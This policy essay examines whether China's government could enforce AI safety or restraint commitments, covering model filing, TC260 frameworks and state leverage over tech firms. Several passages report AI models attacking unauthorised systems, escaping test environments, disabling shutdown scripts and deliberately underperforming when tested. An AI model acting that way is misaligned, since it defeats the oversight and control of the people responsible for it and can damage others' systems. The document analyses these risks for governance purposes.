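# Whether China's government could enforce AI safety or restraint commitments

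## What a restraint commitment would require of the Chinese state

China and the United States make the world's most capable AI models, and in 2026 their leaders began discussing AI's dangers with each other. Some researchers, officials and company heads hope such talks will lead to restraint commitments, meaning promises by governments to limit AI development. Such a promise is useful to the other side only if the government making it can get its own companies, laboratories and officials to keep it. In China, this would be the job of the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, taken together.

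Much American argument about AI safety already rests on a guess about how China would handle a restraint commitment. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the reasoning its author often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down combines two claims: that its leaders don't want to, and that they couldn't make their own industry obey if they did. Leaders who don't want to slow down might change their minds after a better offer or a bad enough accident. But if they wanted to and couldn't enforce it, an agreement would hold back American laboratories while Chinese ones carried on, even if Beijing had signed it sincerely. Hopes for any global approach to AI safety also depend on cooperation between the two countries, according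 to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026).

### Three commitments

"Restraint" covers promises that would ask very different things of a government. Three of them come up most.

A testing duty is a rule that models must pass tests for dangerous abilities before further training, internal use or release. Developers can mostly keep working, but someone the state trusts has to judge whether a model can, for example, break into a computer system without permission. Few companies need watching, because the duty matters mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But the testing has no end date, because a single evaluation misses what changes when a developer updates a model, connects it to new tools or widens its permissions, as Hu Naying explained in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* ("A warning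 on AI overstepping its bounds", 2026). Hu, who works on AI safety governance at CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, wants independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and after every major change. CAICT can already do some of this testing. Its researchers found that certain frontier models, under particular test conditions, attacked real systems they had no authority to access. But Hu conceded that methods for testing models still in development need more work, and a duty to test models during development would depend on those methods.

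In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that Chinese laboratories' testing for the gravest risks was nowhere near the American level. He thought they did little voluntary testing because they already had so many compliance obligations. He also noted that foreign help with testing carries a risk, because learning how to test for a dangerous ability can teach a laboratory something about how to build it.

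A compute limit is a cap on, or licence requirement for, training that uses more than a set amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a training run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of training

A commitment might limit training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report them. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that limit. A developer could therefore reach it in 100 days with roughly 29,000 such chips, or with about 116,000 chips a quarter as fast.

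Installations of that size are hard to hide, which makes the idea attractive. But the law would refer to the product, and an inspector on site can see at most the first factor. The same building can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A developer can also spread a run over several sites or more months. The state therefore has to monitor the companies that own and rent out data centres as well as the AI companies, and some of those data centres are abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Training in such data centres, whether owned or rented, is offshore training, and Chinese inspectors have no right to enter them.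 A compute limit also has no natural end, and a fixed limit weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

A development pause is a halt, for a set time or until a condition is met, to training more capable models. To enforce one, the state has to stop the training itself at every organisation capable of it, including runs already under way. It also has to decide whether the pause forbids training an existing model further, or running small experiments that will make the next large run cheaper. A pause with an end date requires companies to comply for months. If the pause lasts until a scientific problem is solved, they might have to comply for years, while expensive chips stand idle and each company wonders whether the others are complying.

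I don't think the three commitments run consistently from easy to hard in that order. A three-month halt at a handful of companies takes a great deal of authority but not much expertise. A testing duty can fail unnoticed for years, even with all the paperwork in order, because the tests miss what matters.

### Whom the state would have to control

No official list of Chinese frontier developers exists, and the count depends on the definition used. The most often named are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including these three, of "distillation", copying abilities from American models by collecting their output. China called the charge groundless. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu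 also train large models, as do the smaller companies Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Taking these nine together with Huawei and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, a reasonable estimate is about ten serious developers, give or take a few.

Ten companies is a small number for a government that supervises millions of businesses, and officials could summon every chief executive to one room. Enforcement would be somewhat harder than that suggests, though, because the count of ten fits the testing duty best. A compute limit would also have to cover data-centre operators. A pause would also have to cover any company that could reach the frontier while the leaders were stopped, and that group would grow as chips and methods improved.

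The companies' own aims matter too. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson interviewed, pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name as their goal artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Other laboratories have talked on earnings calls about AI that improves itself. Chorzempa called himself an outlier in taking this so seriously. If he is right, a pause would conflict with these companies' purpose, and the state would need to do more than ask for one.

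### Two kinds of power

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, as distinct from its wish to do so. In a 1984 essay on the autonomous power of the state, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions everywhere. Mann's example of despotic power was the Chinese emperor, who in principle owned the whole country and could do as he liked with anyone in it. But an emperor could punish only the people his agents could find. A modern tax office has far less freedom to act as it likes, but it reaches many more people, because it learns what millions of them earn and takes its share before they receive the money.

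The party-state has plenty of despotic power. No court or opposition party would block an order to halt a training run. Whether the state has enough infrastructural power is an open question, because a compute limit, like a tax, works only if officials know what thousands of machines are doing from day to day.

*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, is the classic account of why orders from Beijing aren't carried out. It followed energy decisions through the bureaucracy and gave rise to the idea of "fragmented authoritarianism", in which authority below the top leaders is divided. Each local office answers both to its ministry in Beijing and to the government of its province or city. Ministries and provinces hold the same rank, so neither can command the other and they have to bargain. A policy that needs several of them to cooperate can stall or change.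 The standard example is the Three Gorges Dam. Ministries and provinces argued for decades over its height, cost and flooding before the legislature approved it in 1992.

AI has the same overlaps, with separate agencies for internet content, economic planning, industry and exports. Xi Jinping has since concentrated authority in Party commissions that outrank ministries, so a description from the 1980s probably overstates how easily one ministry could block a decision Xi cared about. It may still be accurate about how decisions are carried out, because the commissions can settle disputes in Beijing but have no inspectors of their own to check data centres in provinces such as Guizhou.

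The party-state has two established ways to get its parts to act together. One is cadre evaluation, the scoring of local officials against targets that affect their promotion or punishment. Under the one-child policy, a local leader who exceeded the birth quota could lose a promotion however fast the economy had grown. The method works better where Beijing can count the result, and officials have many targets at once. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) recounts how the central government has encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster since the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. A restraint commitment would require some of the same officials to restrain AI instead of promoting it.

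The other is campaign-style enforcement, in which top leaders suspend normal routines for a short, intense drive to meet one target. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Beijing in November 2014, officials shut factories across the region and kept half the cars off the capital's roads, and the city had blue skies until the delegates left. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House director for China, described the crackdown on internet companies that began in 2020 in similar terms, as a "regulatory storm". In the ChinaTalk conversation, Gewirtz said AI companies had not yet faced anything like it, partly because AI is such an area of national competition, but he expected that they would.

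### Whether Beijing wants restraint

Whether China could enforce a commitment and whether it would are separate questions, but evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about the other. When a rule goes unenforced, officials may be unable to enforce it, or nobody senior may care. An angry statement from the foreign ministry is not evidence of how well inspectors can read server logs. Ability and willingness also affect each other, because local officials obey according to how serious they think Beijing is, so half-hearted leadership can look like incapacity. The most useful precedents are therefore those where leaders clearly wanted a result and someone measured the outcome.

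Beijing has so far accepted none of the three commitments, though its leaders have agreed to talk. Before Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Sheehan thought the United States, rather than China, was pressing to put AI on the agenda, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how good AI was becoming at hacking. People involved in Chinese policy had told him in September 2025 that the gravest risks were on their agenda but that they had not yet decided what they thought. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing but did not set one up, according to Lim and Kok.

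In Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither has made clear what sort of incident would call for using it, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington, like Beijing, is reluctant to be bound. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

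The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, added a little. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Before the trip, Bessent had expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest any of this comes to a testing duty. One account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported an agreement on guardrails that Xinhua did not mention. Trump used the same occasion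 to oppose global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained open, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chinese officials are less receptive to a pause or slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that argued for slowing the development of new models. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, so that American companies would have enough of a lead to be cautious. The foreign ministry called this fearmongering. The commerce ministry saw it as further proof of an American drive for "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing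 calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), which also collects the views of several Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei admitted slowing down would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. This objection seems the hardest to answer, because China has reason to distrust a proposal to slow down that comes with a plan to keep it behind.

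Yet Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that outsiders read too much into the official anger, nearly all of which concerned how Amodei wrote about China rather than the merits of slowing down. They found that Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In private conversations, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. These conversations are weak evidence, since people who talk to an American think tank may be more open to American ideas than their colleagues are. Still, sceptics can be persuaded, and their doubts about whether a slowdown could work are partly doubts about enforcement.

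The Party's own publications suggest that the leadership currently wants AI to develop quickly but under control. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. Qiushi Online's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary for the website of the Party's main theoretical journal, interpreted this to mean that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. A few days later, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI runs out of control?"), discussed an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into another company's servers. Zhong treated loss of control as a real danger, and wrote that the answer was to speed up AI governance, never to refuse to develop AI.

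The newest of these texts is *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable AI development system") (Zhang, 2026), a 1 December essay by Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences. It calls for safety requirements at every stage from research to retirement, with audits of high-risk systems and rules on who may deploy high-risk applications. Zhang does not make policy, and essays in this genre mostly elaborate on what the leader has already said. But the texts are consistent. They contain official language that could support a testing duty, do not mention a cap on computing power, and are openly hostile to stopping.

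### What enforcement would take

If that changed and the leadership sincerely accepted one of the three commitments, it would need the eight things below. Having most of them might not be enough, since a developer could evade a rule through a single gap.

| Requirement | What the party-state would have to be able to do | Where it weighs most |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Judge a model, and give an order that rival agencies cannot bargain away | Testing duty |
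| Leverage | Make disobedience cost companies and individual researchers more than they gain by it | Development pause |
| Local obedience | Get provinces and cities to act against AI projects they have paid for | Compute limit, development pause |
| Sight | Know where large numbers of chips are, who is using them and for what | Compute limit |
| Control of releases | Stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies | Testing duty |
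| Endurance | Keep enforcing after costs have mounted and the leaders' attention has moved on | Development pause |
| Military reach | Hold the armed forces and security services to the same limits as companies | Compute limit, development pause |
| Proof to outsiders | Give a suspicious foreign government grounds to believe all of this is happening | Any commitment made to another country |

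## The regulators and the rules they already enforce on AI models

China already makes developers get official clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. The agencies that run this system would probably also enforce any requirement to test models for safety, and they would have some role in enforcing a compute limit or a pause in AI development. But they built the system mainly to control what chatbots tell people about politics, and specialists disagree about how much of it would work for controlling dangerous abilities.

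### The agencies, and who could order a halt

Most of China's binding AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes it as the lead author and enforcer of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The CAC is a Party office as well as a regulator. It staffs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's study of how the Chinese and American governments organise AI policy, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

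The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government. The leadership gave it that job after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was, but never announced the decision. Sheehan could not establish how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them through institutes such as CAICT. In 2025 it also took the lead on ethics reviews of AI research. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and advises the leadership on where AI is heading, but now has only an indirect role in regulation. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, and the Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement.

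None of these agencies has an explicit, published power to halt a training run. The CAC can suspend a public service, but a laboratory could keep training models while its chatbot was offline. The government could still find legal cover for a halt easily enough in the National Security Law of 2015, which provides for security reviews of key technologies that may affect national security. That category is broad enough to include a large model.

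It is less clear who would carry out the order. According to the Asia Society, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders since the 2022 Party congress rather than putting it under a single chain of command. Cai Qi oversees the CAC. Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy and, formally, the NDRC, though He Lifeng, who handles trade talks with Washington, still has influence there. Zhang Guoqing is responsible for industry. A permanent rule on frontier models would affect the responsibilities of all four and would probably require long bargaining. A single order from Xi would not, so a short pause might be quicker to start than a testing requirement, even though China has no rules written for a pause.

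### How a model gets through filing

Model filing is the registration and testing that Chinese regulators require before a generative AI service opens to the public. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and filing, and officials interpret this broadly enough to include nearly every public chatbot. A company that builds its product on another company's filed model usually only has to register with the local internet office.

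A developer with its own model applies to the CAC's office in its province or city. It submits a form describing the model and its training data, a security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the workers who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. The developer can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it does the assessment itself, at least three responsible people have to sign the report, including the company's legal representative.

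The tests come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the CAC's guidance. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* appeared in February 2024 and became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others range from stealing trade secrets to giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It then draws samples and has to reach these marks:

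| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

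The questions in the final row cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A model must give acceptable answers to them, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

The local office then reviews the documents and tests the model with its own questions before passing the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the decision. Technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, help with the checks. A developer that fails can correct the model and try again, but can't launch it until it passes. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had audited one company's model in its conference room. The company failed the first time and wasn't sure why. It asked its peers how they had passed, then succeeded on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

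By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing, and by November 2025 the total had passed 600. The CAC was therefore clearing more than one service per working day in 2025. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a higher figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, nearly 1,000 large language models, but that is a count of models, not filings. The CAC's pace is impressive administratively, but it leaves little time for each model. A testing duty would involve perhaps ten developers and require far more work on each of their models.

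The published penalties are mostly small. In 2024 the internet office of Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, found that an AI writing website had produced banned content. It issued a warning and made the operator switch off the writing function for 15 days. In April 2025 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase dealt with about 3,500 AI products, including apps that had skipped filing. These cases show that regulators watch the market after launch and can act against many small operators at once, but they are poor evidence of what the CAC would do to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

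### Where the rules stop

The 2023 measures regulate services, and Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally indefinitely without filing anything. The measures also set rules for training data, but the filing process involves officials only when the developer wants to launch, after most of the training is finished.

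A testing duty that applied only to public release would need very little new law. TC260 could add dangerous abilities to its list of risks, and the CAC could refuse to file any model that failed. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise concerned with AI safety, similarly suggested that regulators could add an assessment of bioweapons risk to the self-assessments that companies already file. Under the general provisions of the 2024 standard, developers should already be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. But TC260 attached no test questions or pass marks to those provisions. A duty to test before further training or internal use would take more, because the CAC would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2 or write a new rule, and it would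 need a way to learn that an unreleased model existed.

The filing system would be of almost no help in enforcing a compute limit. The measures set no threshold for computation, and the CAC's testers read a model's answers, which reveal little about how many chips were used to produce it. The NDRC, which plans the national computing network, and MIIT would probably have to enforce the limit. They would need to require reports from data centres and set up a licensing office, and the NDRC would have to ration computing power after spending years getting it built.

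A pause needs the least technical preparation, but the order would have to bind the research institutes that the measures exempt. The CAC's power to suspend applies to services, so the order would have to come from the State Council, China's cabinet, or from a Party commission. Either body would then have to tell an agency to inspect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that TC260 has written a guide to emergencies at AI services, with four tiers of severity. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) links an AI catastrophe, with damage of billions of dollars or more, to the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Emergency powers of this kind would suit a halt after an accident better than a halt agreed in advance with a foreign government.

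A general AI law could close these gaps at once. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but later plans replaced it with vaguer wording. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one group of scholars drafting a law, argues that the approach is evolving and has not stalled. In two essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang described a shift towards updating many laws where AI affects them, such as the road traffic law. The Cybersecurity Law revision that took effect in January 2026 fits this description. It has a clause on AI but places no new duties on developers.

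The scholars' drafts show how much such a law could contain. The draft by Zhang's group, available in English as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. A 2023 model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences went further, with a "negative list" of AI that nobody could develop or provide without a permit. Such a list would provide a legal basis for all three commitments. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still reporting on expert drafts in October 2026, so a law does not look close to being enacted.

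### What the safety frameworks add

Meanwhile, the most detailed official thinking on dangerous AI has appeared in non-binding documents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has not rushed to make new binding law since 2023 and instead keeps its influence through TC260's technical work. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

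Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, covers loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also introduced five levels of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed that the framework was not binding, but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Sheehan reports that its list of risks has since become a plan for batches of new standards, many of them under a new TC260 working group on AI safety.

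The CAC guided the work on version 3.0, and TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction escape human prediction and control. One of the framework's five guiding principles is to prevent loss of control, using laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

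According to the section on model risks, a model may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The section mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, that deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and that broke out of a test environment into real systems elsewhere. Two of these three cases arose during testing. A model can behave this way before its developer has offered any service to the public, and so before China requires the developer to file the model.

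The framework does not compel laboratories to act on any of this. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a law professor, who called version 3.0 a benchmark that is not mandatory, though regulators may follow it when they supervise companies. The drafters also describe innovation and development as the first priority. But a document's non-binding status matters less in China than it might elsewhere. The 2024 standard on generative AI was also formally a technical document, yet no developer could ignore it, because the officials who decide on filing used it. TC260 produced that standard about six months after the 2023 measures took effect. If the CAC wanted to add tests for deception or cyberattack to the filing process, writing the requirements might take no longer.

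The leadership's view is less clear. Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference contained his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Its contributors doubted that this showed concern about AI developing its own aims, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. That ranking predates Framework 3.0, and official attention seems to have grown since.

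### Whether censors could test for dangerous abilities

China's government can already make hundreds of developers test their models against 31 risks, and can keep a chatbot off the market until it answers questions about history acceptably. Ng's suggestion points to the optimistic view that it could surely also make ten of those developers test whether their models help with bioweapons. Sceptics answer that Chinese regulators lack independence, and that nobody in the system has both the skill and the authority to judge a frontier model.

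The complaint about independence combines two worries. The first is that companies help write the standards for their own products. The drafters of TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI applications included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business, alongside state testing bodies. Companies help write technical standards in most countries because they know the technology, but this matters more in China because they also do much of the testing. A company could help write a weak test and then use it to assess its own product. The second worry is that regulators answer to the Party. This is a good reason to doubt that the CAC would restrain AI against the leadership's wishes, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would do so on the leadership's orders, as a restraint commitment would require. However, a regulator without independence would probably stop reporting bad results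 if the leaders began to regret the commitment.

The objection that regulators lack skill is more serious. Asia Society concludes that Beijing "lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator" and that the bodies that know how to test models have little power, while the powerful ones can't test them. It finds a similar problem in Washington, where the government's main testing centre has no control over model releases.

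China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), doesn't fill the gap. According to Sheehan, it originated in 2024, when the United States was about to host a new international network of such institutes and people working on international AI policy told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to run it, and the government settled on an association of existing bodies, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association formally debuted in Paris in February 2025. Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC, but found it unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members. It does not test models itself, though several members do. Geopolitechs expected it to lose even its role of representing China abroad.

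Some of the CAC's experience would carry over well to enforcing safety commitments. It knows who the developers are and how to get access to their models, it can hold back a launch, and the larger companies already employ people to deal with it. That experience would help less with deciding what to test and whether to believe the results.

Censorship can tolerate more errors than AI safety can. Suppose a model only just passes the refusal test, answering 5% of the questions it should refuse. If attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. A censor can tolerate that, because the company can block the bad answer afterwards and few people will have seen it. But if the answer explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily, giving it even once may be too dangerous.

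Filing checks how a model responds to an ordinary user, whereas a test for dangerous abilities has to find the most the model could do for a determined one. Testers therefore try to get past its refusals, give it tools and let it work on a long task. A model that could break into a hospital's network but usually refuses to might do well in filing and fail the second test. Keyword lists don't help find dangerous abilities, and neither do question banks if a model can recognise a test and underperform, a possibility TC260 itself warns of. Testers may also get less feedback than censors. When censors miss something, users post screenshots within hours and the censors learn from the mistake, but testers may not find out that they missed a dangerous ability until somebody uses it.

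Chinese officials admit to much of this. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that a gap in routine expert testing of models' safety guardrails urgently needs filling. The same report describes the intended design, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In a January 2026 report, CAICT wrote that AI safety is harder to test than traditional cybersecurity and that older management methods fit it poorly. CAICT's safety benchmark included categories such as "Appeal for power", but its published results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, as the newsletter ChinAI noted.

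The technical bodies have more to offer than that suggests, especially on hacking. Besides CAICT's work on models that attack real systems, the state-affiliated think tank that played down loss of control tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The Ministry of State Security and CNCERT have specialists in computer intrusion. Outside the government, Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors frontier models, reported in August 2026 that several had crossed a key risk threshold. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, but the laboratory would be an awkward choice to judge its competitors because it develops large models itself.

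Asia Society found no sign that China's technical institutions have ties to cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions. They also have not placed testers inside the laboratories as deeply as the American centre has. Beijing could order both, and China already has the people to test for hacking, so a testing duty limited to cyberattacks could probably start within a year of a firm decision. Testing for biological weapons would take longer, because it would need secure facilities and specialists who know which answers are dangerous. No country has yet developed reliable tests for loss of control that the CAC could require.

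## How far the party-state controls private AI companies

Most of China's frontier AI developers are private companies, so if experts find a model dangerous, someone must still make the company act on that finding. Officials can pressure private companies in many ways, from removing an app to withholding a passport. They have used nearly all of these methods since 2020, and the companies usually gave in. But most of these cases concerned share sales, competition and data, and there is no public record of a regulator telling a laboratory to stop training a model.

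### The technology crackdown of 2020–22

In October 2020 Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma had built out of Alibaba, was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history. On 24 October Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Financial regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Ant then gave investors their money back. The government can block a listing without inspectors, because a company can't sell shares to the public until the exchange and the securities regulator agree.

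Antitrust fines take longer because the market regulator has to build a case, but it can legally fine a company up to 10% of its annual sales. The regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba on 24 December 2020. In April 2021 it fined the company $2.8 billion, 4% of its domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. Alibaba accepted the penalty the same day and did not appeal.

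The ride-hailing company Didi was less obedient. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested Didi postpone its New York listing and check its data security first. Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from signing up new users. Two days after that, it ordered app stores to remove the app, which did not require Didi's consent. The app stayed out of the stores for 18 months, during which Didi left the New York exchange and was fined about $1.2 billion.

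The cost to the wider industry was enormous, though hard to measure. Alibaba's share price fell by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022, but rising American interest rates and China's COVID lockdowns account for part of that. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing felt free to be harsh because the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021 and many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with America in AI. Then growth fell to about 3% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% by June 2023, and ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers were still behind. The economy probably mattered more than ChatGPT at first. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Vice-Premier Liu He told investors that regulators should finish with the internet platforms as soon as possible.

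Changing how companies behaved took much longer than stopping a transaction. Regulators blocked Ant's listing in a day, but they also wanted it to restructure under the rules for financial companies, and they did not close that case until July 2023. Forced exclusivity, the practice for which Alibaba paid its fine, has lasted longer still. The CAC's new plan for internet and AI companies up to 2030 still lists ending it among its aims, according to Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, in an August 2026 episode of the Trivium China Podcast.

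Schaefer also said that when a regulator tells a Chinese platform to fix something, the company often pays lip service, and the regulator goes away and later returns with the same complaint. Schaefer's example was Chinese shopping platforms that sold illegal goods in Europe. European officials raised the problem with Beijing several times, and Beijing couldn't fix it. Chinese regulators had rarely tried to intervene in sales abroad, so the example is weaker evidence about their power at home. Even so, a laboratory given a vague safety instruction might respond similarly.

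### State directors and Party committees

The state also has two ways to influence a company from inside. One is a small state shareholding with disproportionate rights, often called a "golden share". In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, including a fund that the CAC had helped to set up, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake let the firm appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose an official with a background in propaganda. The subsidiary held licences for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and for a news app, so the state gained a say in the part of ByteDance that mattered most to censors.

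The other means of control is the Party committee. The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, which includes every large technology company. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it has no such right, and its secretary is often one of the company's managers.

In April 2018 regulators permanently closed ByteDance's popular joke-sharing app for vulgar content. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized within a day and promised to strengthen the Party's work in the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. He probably made that promise more because of the threat to ByteDance's other apps than because of the company's Party committee.

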